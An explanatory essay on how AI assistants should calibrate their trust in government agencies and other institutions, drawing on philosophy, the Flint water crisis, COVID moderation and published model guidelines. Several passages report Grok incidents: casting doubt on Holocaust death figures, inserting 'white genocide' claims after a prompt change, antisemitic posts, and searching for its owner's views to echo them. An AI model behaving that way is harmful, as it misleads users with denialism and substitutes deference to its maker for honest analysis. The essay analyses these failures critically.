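# Calibrated trust in institutions in the answers of AI assistants

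## What does it mean for an assistant's trust in an institution to be calibrated?

An assistant's trust in an institution is calibrated when its confidence in the institution's statements matches how often statements of that kind, from that source, prove right. An institution here is a government, agency, regulator, court, statistical office or scientific body that makes public statements in its own name. AI assistants such as ChatGPT, Claude and Grok rely on institutions for many of the facts in their answers, and usually do so when asked about the safety of a vaccine or the size of an economy. People also ask assistants directly whether they should believe an institution. The idea of calibrated trust draws on long-standing work by philosophers and political scientists on when people ought to trust institutions, and on forecasting, where probabilities are calibrated if events given a 70%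 chance happen about 70% of the time.

*@GROKSET* (Migliarini, Ercevik and colleagues, 2026) collects about 1.1 million posts from conversations involving Grok, the chatbot built into the social network X, between March and early October 2025. In one conversation, a user asked about the side effects of thimerosal, a mercury-based preservative in some vaccines. Grok said they were usually mild and cited data from the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC). The user later asked whether the CDC is a reliable source. Grok replied that the agency had a strong track record in data-driven guidance but was "not flawless", and that inconsistent messages during COVID had reduced some users' trust in it.

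An assistant asked whether the CDC can be trusted could answer in three ways. It could say yes, because the CDC is the national authority. It could say no, because government agencies answer to politicians and protect themselves. Or it could say what the agency is reliable about and why. For instance, the CDC's counts of reported diseases come from health departments that follow published case definitions, and outsiders can check the totals. Its early judgments about a new virus rest on thin evidence, so some will need revising. Its recommendations mix findings with judgments about which risks are worth taking.

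Grok's reply is nearer to the third answer than to the other two, but it leaves out which kinds of guidance have the strong record. Its main reason for doubt is that some people came to trust the agency less, which is a fact about those people. Inconsistent messages might be evidence of error, since two contradictory statements cannot both be right, but the agency may also have changed its advice as the data changed, and the user can't tell from the reply which happened.

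### Trust and trustworthiness

Grok's reply conflates trust with trustworthiness, which the research literature keeps separate. Trust is an attitude of the person who relies on someone, and trustworthiness is a property of whoever that person relies on. *An Integrative Model of Organizational Trust* (Mayer, Davis and Schoorman, 1995) defined trust as a willingness to be vulnerable to another party, in the expectation that the party will do something that matters to the truster, whether or not the truster can monitor that party. Applied to statements, this means a willingness to rely on what an institution says without checking it. The definition doesn't require an inner feeling, so it fits software well enough. The part about vulnerability transfers badly, because the truster takes the risk in the original model, but when an assistant wrongly accepts an agency's word, the loss falls on the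 user who acts on the answer and not on the assistant.

The same paper divides trustworthiness into ability, benevolence and integrity. Ability means the skills that make a party competent in some domain. Benevolence is the wish to do good to the truster, apart from any profit motive. Integrity means holding to principles that the truster finds acceptable. Each is a matter of degree and can vary independently of the others. For a public body, a shortage of each corresponds roughly to a different way of being wrong. An agency short on ability makes honest mistakes, one short on integrity says things it does not believe, and one short on benevolence may mislead the public with true statements by publishing only the figures that suit it.

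Mayer and colleagues were explaining why people trust, so their model uses ability, benevolence and integrity as the truster perceives them. Calibrated trust also requires those perceptions to be accurate. An assistant that learned about an agency from what people write about it may have absorbed the agency's reputation, which can be better or worse than its record.

They also separate trust from predictability. A boss who always punishes employees for bringing bad news is predictable, but no employee will trust him with it. Similarly, a ministry that denies every accident is predictable, but its denials give an assistant no evidence about whether an accident happened. If the ministry does admit an accident, the admission is strong evidence that one happened. Calibration requires only that the assistant have accurate confidence in a source's statements, which it can have without a good opinion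 of the source.

### Well-placed trust

The philosopher Onora O'Neill has argued for two decades that politicians and commentators have the wrong goal when they say that trust has fallen and society should rebuild it. She wants more trust in the trustworthy and less in the untrustworthy. In her 2013 talk *What we don't understand about trust*, she called more trust "a stupid aim" and said that "intelligently placed and intelligently refused trust is the proper aim." The people who gave their savings to the fraudster Bernard Madoff, for example, had too much trust.

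O'Neill bases her argument on how people trust in ordinary life. She says that most people, if asked whether they trust primary school teachers, would sensibly reply "To do what?" She might trust a teacher to teach a class to read but not to drive the school minibus. The judgment is about whether a particular person is competent, honest and reliable in a particular task. O'Neill's earlier BBC essay, *Which comes first*, concludes that trustworthiness has priority over trust, because people can place trust well only after judging trustworthiness "in specific matters".

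In her 2002 Reith Lectures, excerpted as *Without Trust We Cannot Stand*, O'Neill said that well-placed trust "grows out of active inquiry rather than blind acceptance", and that citing an authority establishes nothing by itself. People need to trace a specific claim to a specific source and run some check on that source. She also conceded that checking has to stop somewhere. Nobody needs trust when they have a guarantee or a proof, so trust always goes beyond the evidence and will sometimes be misplaced. So even a calibrated assistant will believe some false official statements, but only about as often as its stated confidence implies.

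*In Praise of Skepticism*, by the political scientist Pippa Norris (2022), distinguishes four cases based on whether people trust an authority and whether the authority deserves their trust.

| | The institution is trustworthy | The institution is untrustworthy |
|---|---|---|
| **People trust it** | Skeptical trust (warranted) | Credulous trust (mistaken) |
| **People distrust it** | Cynical mistrust (mistaken) | Skeptical mistrust (warranted) |

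"Skeptical" here means responsive to evidence, so a skeptic can still trust a great deal. Cynics underestimate how well an institution performs, and credulous people overestimate it. Norris considers both errors risky and concludes that people commonly underestimate the danger of citizens trusting the authorities too readily.

In *Is a Crisis of Trust Necessarily a Bad Thing?*, Stoker, Jennings and Norris used an earlier version of the scheme to classify countries. They compared public confidence in national political institutions across 58 societies with World Bank estimates of how well each country is governed. By this measure, trust was warranted in Norway and Sweden, and mistrust was warranted in Iraq, Mexico and Peru. People in China, Russia and Bangladesh expressed more confidence than the estimates justified. The United States fell near the line between warranted trust and cynicism.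 The study relied on one official body, the World Bank, to judge whether people should trust others, and any attempt to measure calibration will have the same problem.

A reviewer of *In Praise of Skepticism* objected in 2023 that the word "credulous" blames citizens for believing too readily, when those in a country where the state controls the media may have no other source of information. The objection has some force for people but less for an assistant that can read foreign and independent sources, so "credulous" may be the right word for such an assistant.

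The four cases also show what is wrong with fully endorsing the CDC or treating it with blanket suspicion. Either attitude might happen to be right, just as an assistant that distrusts every government will be right about some of them. But the assistant would have distrusted those governments whatever they had done, so a user can't learn anything about them from its distrust.

### Putting a number on it

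Calibration replaces the two settings for trust in Norris's table, on and off, with a scale. *The Polite Liar* (2025), an essay on how language models express confidence, gives the simple example of a model that answers 50 trivia questions with 70% confidence each and gets exactly 35 right. Since 35 is 70% of 50, the model is calibrated on those questions. It would have been underconfident if it had got 45 right, and overconfident if it had got 25 right.

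We can check whether an assistant's trust in an institution is calibrated by comparing its confidence in the institution's statements with how often they prove right. Suppose later evidence has settled 200 statements by a health agency. Of 100 counts of past cases, 97 proved right, and of 100 forecasts of next month's cases, 57 did. The agency was therefore right 77% of the time overall. An assistant that gave every statement 77% confidence would be calibrated over the whole set, but its confidence would be 20 points too low for the counts and 20 points too high for the forecasts. A user who asked only about forecasts would always get an overconfident answer.

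This is why calibration has to be judged separately for each kind of statement, and why a single score for "the CDC" is of little use. O'Neill makes the same point with her example of the teacher and the minibus, and Mayer and colleagues call trust "domain specific" because ability is. An agency may have excellent laboratories and poor economists. It may also have reason to shade the truth on one subject, such as its own failures, and none on another.

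Deciding how finely to divide an institution's statements is harder, and there is no fixed rule for it. Broad categories can mix statements that differ in kind, such as counts and forecasts, but narrow ones may contain too few cases to judge reliability. If an agency has made ten statements of some narrow kind and seven proved right, the true rate could plausibly lie anywhere from about 40% to about 90%. An older record may also be a poor guide if the agency's staff or rules have since changed. Bayesian updating, the standard method for revising a probability as evidence comes in, helps with small and ageing records.

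An assistant can be calibrated without telling good statements from bad ones. It could give every statement the average rate at which statements of its kind prove true, and never notice that a particular forecast was plainly absurd. Scoring rules such as the Brier score, the average squared gap between stated probabilities and outcomes, reward an assistant for making this distinction as well as for matching the average.

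### Statements that an institution makes true

Some official statements set rules, and these rule-setting statements cannot be wrong in the ordinary way. When a tax authority with the power to set a filing deadline announces one, the announcement makes it the deadline. But a factual statement, such as a claim that a drug is safe, is true or false whatever the institution says.

An assistant needs different grounds for trusting an agency's rule-setting statements than for trusting its factual ones. With a rule-setting statement, the assistant needs to know whether the text is genuine and current, and whether the agency had the power to issue it (a court may later strike a rule down). The agency's competence and honesty hardly matter. A corrupt and incompetent tax office still sets the deadline, so an assistant would be wrong to hedge about the date because of the office's poor reputation.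 With a factual statement, the assistant has to rely mostly on the agency's competence and honesty.

Many documents contain both statements that an institution makes true by issuing them and statements that it can get wrong. A regulator's approval of a drug makes its sale legal, but the same document may also state that the drug's benefits outweigh its risks, which the approval does not make true. A health agency decides what counts as a case of a disease in its statistics, but not how many people meet that definition. Announcements of future actions, such as a central bank's plan to hold interest rates steady, fall in between because the institution controls the outcome but can change its plans.

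An agency's track record is misleading if it combines statements that set rules with statements of fact. If an agency has made 90 rule-setting statements, all true because the agency issued them, and 10 factual statements, of which 5 proved right, its overall record is 95%. But its record is only 50% on the factual statements, where a user needs to know whether to believe it.

### Where an assistant shows its trust

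An assistant's trust in an institution is most visible in an explicit verdict, like Grok's on the CDC. Such verdicts are easy to collect and easy to make sound balanced, but they may be a poor guide to what the assistant does elsewhere. O'Neill tells of a woman who complained that she did not trust surgeons and that, even worse, her operation had been postponed. An assistant can similarly call an agency questionable when asked about it, yet rely on its figures in every other answer.

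An assistant's trust in an institution also affects answers that rely on the institution's claims. When an assistant says that a side effect is rare because an agency says so, its confidence depends partly on how much it trusts the agency, whether or not it names the agency. Its confidence also depends on how well it remembers or reads what the agency published. Suppose an assistant reports an agency's figures correctly 95% of the time, and figures of that kind prove right 80% of the time. If the two kinds of error are independent, its answers will be right about 76% of the time. Anyone measuring the assistant's trust in the agency has to separate these two factors.

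An assistant's wording also has to match its confidence. In the trivia example from *The Polite Liar*, a model that states all 50 answers without hedging misleads its users 30% of the time, although its internal probabilities are exactly right. Researchers call the match between how decisive a sentence sounds and how confident the model is "faithful calibration". *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?* (2026) distinguishes this from calibration against the facts. A model that was certain of everything a ministry said, and sounded certain, would be perfectly faithful but could be wrong half the time. Calibrated trust needs both kinds of calibration to be useful to a reader. Stating confidence as a number does not remove the problem. *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) lists among its limitations the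 risk that users will rely too heavily on a precise figure even when calibration is good on average.

The third place is the choice of whom to cite, which can be made before anyone asks a question. *Learning from AVA* (2026) describes an assistant for development research whose answers draw on a curated collection of World Bank reports. Some users gave the source as a reason for confidence, and one said the material came from the "World Bank or World Health Organization or UNDP" (the UN's development programme). They also valued links to the exact page behind each claim, and that the assistant declined to answer when it lacked evidence. The page links are close to what O'Neill asks for, since they let a reader check. Confidence in the name is justified only as far as the reports are reliable, and interviews with users cannot show how reliable they are.

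All three places appear in the exchange about thimerosal. Grok chose the CDC as its source and described the side effects as mild based on the CDC's data. It gave its opinion of the agency only two questions later, because the user asked.

### Trust in the assistant itself

Here, "calibrated trust" concerns how far an assistant should rely on an institution. In most writing on technology, the term concerns how far people should trust a machine. Lee and See's *Trust in automation*, a much-cited review, studied how trust guides people's reliance on automated systems too complex for them to understand completely. Parashou, in an essay on trust in language models, also recommends calibrated trust in this sense, as confidence that fits a system's actual capabilities and limits.

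A user's trust in an assistant can be well calibrated even if the assistant's trust in institutions is not, and the reverse is also possible. A user may judge correctly that an assistant is good at arithmetic and poor at law, while the assistant believes whatever any ministry says. Or the assistant may weigh official sources very well for a user who believes nothing it says. The two kinds of trust are connected in practice, because a user who accepts the assistant's answers without checking them also accepts, usually without noticing, its judgment about which sources to believe.

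## Should an assistant defer to official bodies, judge for itself, or try to build trust?

Developers who want calibrated trust still have to choose how an assistant should achieve it. The assistant could defer to official bodies, report who says what without taking a side, weigh the evidence for itself, or support trust in institutions on the ground that societies need it. xAI, the company that makes Grok, has at times asked for something closer to suspicion, with the assistant doubting official and media claims by default until someone shows that they are true.

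The water crisis in Flint, Michigan, shows how much these policies can differ. The city switched to river water in April 2014, and state officials did not require the treatment that stops old pipes from corroding. In July 2015 a spokesman for the state's environment department said that anyone worried about lead in the water "can relax". The department's tests put lead below the federal action level, but only after officials had dropped two high samples. By late September, researchers at Virginia Tech had found high lead levels in water from Flint homes, and a local pediatrician, Mona Hanna-Attisha, had found that the share of young children with raised blood lead levels had roughly doubled. The state disputed these findings before accepting them around the start of October. Suppose a resident had asked an AI assistant in late September whether the tap water was safe.

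| Policy | Answer to the resident |
|---|---|
| Defer to official bodies | Yes. The state has tested the water and it meets federal standards. |
| Report who says what | The state says it is safe. Virginia Tech and a local pediatrician say it is not. |
| Weigh the evidence | Probably not. Two independent sets of measurements count for more than the state's tests. |
| Support trust | The state is watching the water closely and can answer your concerns. |
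| Suspect official claims | No. Officials always say the water is safe. |

The last answer is right about Flint, but an assistant with that policy would give it in every other town too.

### Deferring to official bodies

The philosopher John Hardwig gave the classic argument for deference in his 1985 paper *Epistemic Dependence*. Most people cannot assess the evidence that a drug works or that a bridge will hold. But they can have good reason to think an expert has assessed it, and Hardwig argued that this makes it rational to adopt the expert's conclusion. A layperson who insists on working it out alone will end up with a cruder belief that fewer people have tested. Experts depend on each other in the same way. Hardwig's example was a physics paper with 99 authors, none of whom could have carried out or checked the whole experiment. Even they had to take part of their result on trust, so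 outsiders can hardly avoid doing the same.

Official bodies also have powers that an assistant lacks. A drug regulator can demand patient-level data from a trial, and its officials answer to courts and legislatures for their mistakes. Deference also has the usual advantages of a rule. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out the values and behavior that the AI company Anthropic wants from its model Claude, generally favors good judgment over strict rules. But it grants that rules are more predictable and make a model harder to manipulate, and says they make most sense when errors have very serious consequences or when "individual judgment may be insufficiently robust". Some questions about official advice fit that description well. Someone who asks for the maximum daily dose of a painkiller, for example, is better off with the published limit than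 with an assistant's own reading of the literature.

Deferring to an official body reduces accuracy only slightly while the body is reliable. If its statements of some kind prove right 90% of the time, an assistant that believes every one with complete confidence gets a Brier score of 0.10 (lower is better), hardly worse than the 0.09 it would get by giving each statement 90%. If the body is right only 60% of the time, complete confidence scores 0.40, while giving each statement 60% scores 0.24. An assistant that always defers also has no way to notice that the body's reliability has dropped.

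That makes Flint a bad case for the policy. An agency can also become less reliable suddenly. When the CDC rewrote its webpage on vaccines and autism in November 2025, an assistant that simply followed the agency would have had to change its answer immediately.

A defender of deference can reply that the assistant should follow what most competent bodies say, so that an agency's counterparts abroad can outweigh it if it is captured or careless. This is better than deferring to a single agency, and it would have dealt with the CDC's page. It would not have helped much in Flint, where few bodies had looked at the water and those that had disagreed. An official at the federal Environmental Protection Agency had warned about lead in an internal memo in June 2015, while the state was denying that there was a problem. When authorities disagree, an assistant that defers to them still has to judge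 for itself which one to believe.

### Two platforms that tried it

As a working rule, social media companies deferred to official bodies during the COVID-19 pandemic. In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization (WHO) and other health bodies, Facebook added more claims, including that the virus was man-made, to the list of false claims it removed. On 26 May 2021 it took that claim off the list, citing ongoing investigations into the virus's origin and the advice of public health experts.

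No decisive evidence had turned up in those three and a half months, but expert and official opinion had changed. Eighteen scientists had published a letter in the journal *Science* in mid-May, asking investigators to take both a natural and a laboratory origin seriously. On the day Facebook changed its rule, President Biden announced that he had given US intelligence agencies 90 days to report on the question.

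Facebook removed the claim that people made the virus, which is narrower than the claim that it escaped from a laboratory, since a laboratory can leak a natural virus. Most US intelligence agencies judged in August 2021, with low confidence, that nobody had genetically engineered it, so it would be wrong to conclude that Facebook had suppressed a truth. But Facebook was poorly calibrated, because by removing the claim it treated the matter as settled when the evidence that health bodies had in February 2021 was inconclusive.

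YouTube made deference to health authorities an explicit policy. From May 2020 it banned videos that contradicted medical information about COVID-19 from the WHO or local health authorities, so what users could say depended on the current guidance. In August 2021 YouTube suspended the US senator Rand Paul for a week for saying in a video that most masks sold over the counter don't work. In January 2022 the CDC revised its advice to say that loosely woven cloth masks protect least, which was closer to Paul's claim but not as strong. YouTube dropped the last of its separate COVID-19 rules in December 2024, and in September 2025 its parent company, Alphabet, told Congress that it would give creators banned under such rules a way to return.

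There was a decent case for these rules at the time. People were posting videos about drinking bleach, and a company that reviews millions of posts needs a test that moderators can apply without expertise in virology. But a moderator can only remove a post, label it or leave it up, while an assistant can explain how unlikely a claim is and who disagrees, so it has much less reason to treat official guidance as final.

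### Reporting who says what

An assistant that only attributes claims will rarely say anything false. For example, "The state says the water is safe" was true throughout the Flint crisis, even though the water was unsafe. Attribution also gives readers a specific claim they can trace to a specific source, as O'Neill asks, and it keeps an AI company in California from settling disputes for everyone else.

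OpenAI comes close to this policy in parts of its Model Spec, the public document that describes how its models should behave. In its summary of the February 2025 version, OpenAI asked its models to avoid "steering users with an agenda" and default to objectivity, while being willing to explore any topic from any perspective. OpenAI built the latest version, dated 29 October 2026, around five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about. In *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, Mowshowitz (2026) compared the text with the previous version and found the two similar in philosophy and practice.

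Objectivity remains one of the stronger defaults. Users can ask the model to argue for a side, but it shouldn't infer from their history that they want it to. OpenAI's *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026) explains that if a user wants "a different factual stance", an explicit instruction keeps the change visible. So someone whose past chats show a dislike of the CDC should get the same account of a vaccine as anyone else. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) describes an August 2026 revision that also clarified how a model should handle false or unsupported premises. This is relevant to questions such as "Since the CDC lies about everything, what should I take instead?"

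An assistant can be objective in this sense and still give an answer. In the February 2025 version, OpenAI ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst: a confident right answer, a hedged right answer, no answer, a hedged wrong answer and a confident wrong answer. An assistant that always reports both sides and stops there never does better than the third outcome, no answer.

The Flint resident was in this position, with two conflicting reports about the water. The policy of reporting who said what is also easy to exploit. From the 1950s onward, American tobacco companies paid for research and publicity meant to keep the link between smoking and cancer looking uncertain. In 1965, an assistant following this policy would have told smokers that the surgeon general blamed cigarettes for lung cancer and that the industry's research council considered the case unproven. It would have described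 both positions accurately, and many smokers would have taken the answer as permission to keep smoking.

A careful defender of this policy would have the assistant report each view in proportion to its support and mention who paid for the research. That answers the objection about tobacco companies, but it requires the assistant to judge how much support each view has, which is most of the work of weighing the evidence. The policy works best for disputes about values. For example, whether a state should require vaccination for school entry depends partly on how much liberty matters, a question on which an assistant has no special knowledge.

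### Supporting trust because societies need it

In economics, a public good benefits everyone, including people who did nothing to provide it, and one person's benefit leaves no less for others. Trust in institutions has some of these features. People who believe a health agency get vaccinated, which also protects neighbors who don't believe it. One sneering answer about the agency does almost no harm, but an assistant may give a similar answer to millions of people, and none of them suffers all the harm if trust collapses.

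Some evidence supports this. In a 2022 paper in *The Lancet*, Thomas Bollyky and colleagues compared COVID-19 infection rates in 177 countries. Countries where people trusted their government more had fewer infections, and the link was stronger for trust in other people. Their model implies that infections worldwide would have been about 13% lower if every country had roughly Denmark's level of trust in government, and about 40% lower if every country had roughly its level of trust in other people. These are correlations, and a competent government might both earn trust and control a disease, so the effect of trust alone could be much smaller.

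Banking is a purer case. A sound bank can fail because its depositors believe it will and all withdraw their money at once. When a regulator says the bank is safe, the statement is more likely to be true if people believe it. An assistant that casually speculates about the regulator's motives could therefore help cause the bank to fail.

Even so, the policy asks the assistant to choose its words for their effect on trust, and sometimes that will conflict with telling the user what is likely to be true. Officials have also chosen their words for effect. Early in 2020, US health officials told the public not to buy masks, and the surgeon general said masks were not effective for the general public. Anthony Fauci, then the government's best-known infectious disease expert, later said officials had worried about a shortage for health workers. That was a good reason to ask people to leave masks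 for hospitals, but it was not evidence that masks don't work. Critics have cited the reversal against health agencies ever since.

The worst outcome is that an assistant builds trust in an institution that doesn't deserve it. In Flint, that would have meant more children drinking the water. Defenders of trust-building answer that they would support only trustworthy institutions, and only by honest means, such as explaining how a statistical office collects its figures or why advice changed. An assistant should give these explanations, which would better inform Norris's cynics, who underrate institutions that perform well. But to know which institutions to support, it must first judge for itself which are trustworthy, and it can then just report that judgment. O'Neill's objection to "more trust" as a goal also applies here.

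OpenAI has a further reason for caution. It says that benefiting humanity is the company's own goal, but it doesn't want its models to pursue that goal autonomously, because the company would then be "adjudicating morality at a very broad level". The October 2026 Spec, as quoted by Mowshowitz, warns that a model weakens people's agency if it decides for them, without telling them, what they want or which future is best. An assistant that slanted its answers to protect confidence in a ministry would be making that kind of decision without its users' knowledge.

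### Suspicion as a default

Official statements, and news reports that repeat them, make up a large share of the text about many public questions. A model trained on that text may accept an agency's claims mainly because so many pages repeat them, and making it more suspicious might then improve its calibration. Officials and editors also have interests to protect, and in a country where the government controls the press, suspicion is usually the better guess.

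xAI has published many of the instructions that it gives Grok ahead of each conversation, known as a system prompt. In the version from May 2025, Grok was to be "extremely skeptical" and to follow the line "You do not blindly defer to mainstream authority or media." The prompt also told it to treat search results as a first pass and to express uncertainty when unsure. Two months later, as Fortune (2025) reported, xAI instructed Grok to "assume subjective viewpoints sourced from the media are biased".

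The May instruction is one-sided because it singles out mainstream authority and the media for doubt, with no matching warning about anonymous posts on X, which Grok also reads. Its literal wording is unobjectionable, since nobody recommends blind deference. But for most questions of fact, a census bureau deserves more trust than a stranger, so an assistant that demands more proof from the bureau is miscalibrated.

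In mid-May 2025 a user asked Grok how many Jews the Nazis killed. Grok replied that mainstream sources gave a figure of around six million, but that it was "skeptical of these figures without primary evidence" because numbers can be manipulated for political reasons. There is plenty of primary evidence. A German telegram from January 1943 records 1,274,166 arrivals at the camps of a single killing program by the end of 1942, and an SS statistician compiled a wider report for Himmler that spring. Historians have also compared censuses from before and after the war. Their estimates range from about 5.1 million to a little over 6 million and rest on several independent kinds of record, which no single institution could have forged.

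Grok called for evidence but didn't look for any, and it treated possible manipulation as a reason for doubt without any sign that manipulation had occurred. The reply resembles careful thinking because it mentions evidence and motive, but the same two sentences would cast equal doubt on any official number.

It is unclear how far the prompt was to blame. xAI said that an unauthorized change to Grok's instructions on 14 May had led the chatbot to bring up "white genocide" in South Africa in unrelated conversations. Grok later attributed its Holocaust answer to the same change, but a chatbot's account of why it said something is weak evidence. The prompts xAI publishes are also an incomplete record. After Grok produced antisemitic posts in July 2025, xAI blamed a prompt containing a line that the programmer Simon Willison noticed was missing from its published prompt history.

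Another fault from that July shows that a model told to be wary of authority can still defer to one. When a user asked Grok 4 for its opinion, the model reasoned that an AI has none, then searched for what xAI or its owner Elon Musk had said so that it could match them. Willison records that xAI fixed this by adding a line requiring that responses stem from Grok's "independent analysis".

Defenders of suspicion can fairly say that these were badly executed versions of their policy, and that a good one would doubt every source equally until it had seen the evidence. But an assistant that gives 50% to every statement from a body that is right 90% of the time scores 0.25 on the Brier measure, worse than the 0.10 it would get by believing everything. With a body that is right 60% of the time, it still scores 0.25, slightly worse than the 0.24 of a calibrated assistant. So universal suspicion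 loses little when institutions are unreliable, but it discards most of the information that reliable ones provide.

### Weighing the evidence

Under the remaining policy, the assistant treats an official statement as evidence, often very strong evidence, and combines it with whatever else it knows. This policy is the closest to calibration, and *Claude’s Constitution* endorses it. Askell and colleagues want Claude to have calibrated uncertainty, based on evidence and sound reasoning, even where that is in tension with the positions of official scientific or government bodies. They also accept that people often have to rely on sources they can't check, such as a doctor or an encyclopedia. They consider this trust appropriate if the source is reliable and people would trust it less if it weren't.

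OpenAI's documents address this question less directly. The Model Spec ranks instructions by authority in a "chain of command", and its October 2025 version gives "no authority" to text that a model retrieves with a tool (OpenAI, 2025). The model should therefore ignore any commands in such text, whether it comes from a ministry's webpage or a stranger's blog. This rule does not cover how far the model should believe the factual claims in either source.

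Whether an assistant can be trusted to weigh evidence depends on how its judgment compares with the institution's. Suppose an agency makes 1,000 factual statements and 950 are right. An assistant that accepts them all makes 50 errors. A second assistant disputes 100 of the statements and catches 30 of the agency's errors, but the other 70 were correct. It makes 90 errors: the 70 it introduced and the 20 it missed. If it had disputed only 40 statements and caught the same 30 errors, it would have made 30 errors. When the choice is between accepting and rejecting, independent judgment reduces errors only if more than half of the assistant's objections are right.

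### Is a model a novice?

Alvin Goldman, a philosopher of knowledge, asked in a 2001 paper, *Experts: Which Ones Should You Trust?*, how a layperson can choose between two experts who disagree. His novice either has no opinions on the subject or has too little confidence in them to use them in making the choice. Goldman listed five kinds of evidence that such a person could still use:

- the arguments that the experts give for their own views and against their rival's
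- how many other experts agree with each side
- what people qualified to judge experts think of them, including their credentials
- the experts' interests and biases
- their past track records

Agreement from more institutions adds evidence for a claim only if they would be more likely to agree when it is true than when it is false, for instance because they ran their own tests. Goldman imagined a guru whose followers believe whatever he believes. Since they would agree with him whether he was right or wrong, their agreement adds no evidence, however many of them there are. Twelve agencies that copied one WHO statement should therefore count about as much as the WHO alone.

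Goldman thought track records were especially useful because a novice can sometimes check them directly. A novice who can't check an astronomer's calculations can still see whether an eclipse happens at the predicted place and time.

In most sciences, a current model isn't a novice by Goldman's definition. It can read the papers behind an agency's statement, recalculate a result and detect when a trial reported a different outcome from the one registered. This lets it use the first kind of evidence, the arguments themselves, which novices find hardest to judge. In Flint, it could have read the sampling rules and flagged that officials had dropped two homes.

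In other respects the model is still an outsider. A regulator may have confidential data on every patient in a trial, while the model has only the published summary. The model's opinion may also be less independent than it looks. If it learned that a pesticide is safe from thousands of pages repeating one regulator's finding, its agreement, like that of the guru's follower, shouldn't make anyone more confident in the regulator. It also can't rely on how persuasive its own reasoning sounds, because a language model can write a fluent argument for either side.

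The answer varies with the subject and the kind of statement, just as an agency's reliability does. A model may be an expert on whether a published analysis supports its conclusion but close to a novice on what a food inspector saw last week. When an assistant contradicts an agency, the user faces Goldman's original problem with one more expert, and has to decide which of them to believe. The most useful evidence would be the assistant's record in past disagreements.

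### When to think you know better

In his 2017 book *Inadequate Equilibria*, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer on rationality and AI, examines how reliable institutions are, starting with financial markets. An ordinary investor shouldn't expect to estimate a widely traded stock's value more accurately than its market price does, because anyone who could do so could make money by trading, and those trades would move the price. Most institutions have no such mechanism. Nobody can get rich by betting against a mistaken health guideline, so the mistake may persist even when many people have noticed it.

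Yudkowsky describes three ways this happens. The people who decide may gain nothing from deciding well. The people who know better may be unable to prove it to those who decide. Or everyone involved may be stuck in a bad arrangement that no one can leave on their own, as when researchers have to publish in prestigious journals because employers look for them. An outsider who wants to overrule an institution should first be able to explain why the people inside it have not already fixed the error. The state's denials in Flint are easy to explain, because the department that judged the water had also approved its treatment, so its staff had a good deal to lose by finding lead.

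Yudkowsky's main example is the Bank of Japan. He believed that it was creating too little money and that Japan was losing an enormous amount of growth as a result. He argued that the bank's governors would not personally gain from a better policy. The bank changed course in 2013, and in his account the economy improved. Yudkowsky had sided with some economists against others rather than working out the criticism himself. He thinks that picking the right experts in an existing dispute is much more common than discovering something that all of them missed.

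Gregory Lewis argued for the opposite policy in his 2017 essay *In defence of epistemic modesty*. He held that a person should count their own view as one opinion among those of everyone equally well placed to judge, and that experts are usually better placed. Anyone can tell a story about bad incentives, and cranks tell such stories about every institution they dislike. It's also hard to learn much from Yudkowsky's examples, because he chose them and there are only a few.

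The objection is serious for people, who seldom disagree with an institution often enough to learn how often they are right. A model is easier to test, because researchers can show it thousands of past official statements, withhold what came later, and count how often its objections were right. Until a developer has done that for a given kind of statement, Lewis's modesty is the safer default, and an assistant should depart from a reliable body only when the contrary evidence is strong and the assistant can identify what the body got wrong.

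### One judgment, millions of readers

The most serious risk of independent judgment is scale. A doctor who wrongly dismisses an official warning misleads a few hundred patients, but an assistant with the same mistaken belief passes it on to everyone who asks. Askell and colleagues warn about this in the same document where they ask for independence from official bodies. Claude talks to so many people at once, they write, that nudging them toward its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same. Deference also carries this risk, since millions of people would then get the agency's mistakes. But it doesn't reduce the number of separate judgments, because an assistant that follows the agencies of different countries will also repeat their disagreements.

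The US government has complicated the question by setting conditions on the models it buys. Executive Order 14319, which President Trump signed in July 2025, directs federal agencies to buy only language models that are "truth-seeking" and ideologically neutral. Such models should prioritize historical accuracy, scientific inquiry and objectivity, and "acknowledge uncertainty where reliable information is incomplete or contradictory". In December 2025, the White House budget office told agencies how to write these requirements into contracts. If an agency cancels a contract because the vendor broke the rules, the vendor may have to pay for the model's removal.

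The order's wording about uncertainty is consistent with good calibration. But the order also lists diversity, equity and inclusion as an example of ideological dogma, and the agencies that buy the models decide whether the models comply. A vendor whose model contradicts an agency on a question of fact may be contradicting its own customer. The order has no rule for that situation, and a cautious vendor might respond by making the model more agreeable.

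People who favor independent judgment can partly answer the worry about scale by having the assistant give its reasons along with its conclusion. If it states the official position, where it disagrees and on what evidence, readers can check its claim or reject it. Its advice also needn't follow whichever side it thinks is more likely to be right. In September 2015 an assistant could have told the Flint resident that the state considered the water safe, that independent tests of homes and of children's blood suggested otherwise, and that the state had left out two of its highest readings. Even if it gave the state a 70% chance of being right, it should have recommended a filter, because a filter is cheap and lead poisoning in children is permanent.

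## Can opinion surveys tell a model how far to trust an institution?

Surveys of public trust measure how many people trust an institution, which is different from how reliable its statements are. An assistant that weighs an official statement as evidence needs some idea of that reliability, and surveys are a convenient place to look because pollsters cover most countries and update many of their figures every year. In AP-NORC's *State of the Facts 2026* (2026), a poll of 1,036 US adults in late July and early August, 11% had a great deal or quite a bit of trust in information about the government from federal agencies. If an assistant took this to mean that an agency's statement has an 11% chance of being true, it would have to judge nearly everything the agencies publish to be false.

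A more sensible proposal is to use the surveys to rank institutions, so that the assistant relies more on those that more people trust. That would work if public trust followed reliability closely enough.

### The newest figures

The OECD, an organization of mostly rich democracies, published the widest comparison of trust in governments in *Drivers of trust over time* (2026). In late 2025, survey teams asked adults in 33 member countries, mostly online, how much they trusted their national government on a scale from 0 to 10. The United States did not take part, but the Partnership for Public Service, a nonprofit in Washington, asked Americans the same question in spring 2026. Based on their answers, the United States would rank 31st out of 39 countries, level with Latvia (*How trust in the U.S. government compares with democracies from around the world*, 2026).

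American pollsters have also asked since 1958 how often people can trust the government in Washington to do what is right. *Public Trust in Government* (Bell, 2025) reports that the share answering "just about always" or "most of the time" fell from 73% in 1958 to 17% in September 2025. The Marquette Law School Poll (2026) asked 1,514 adults the same question in June 2026 and also asked about 18 separate institutions, including the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines.

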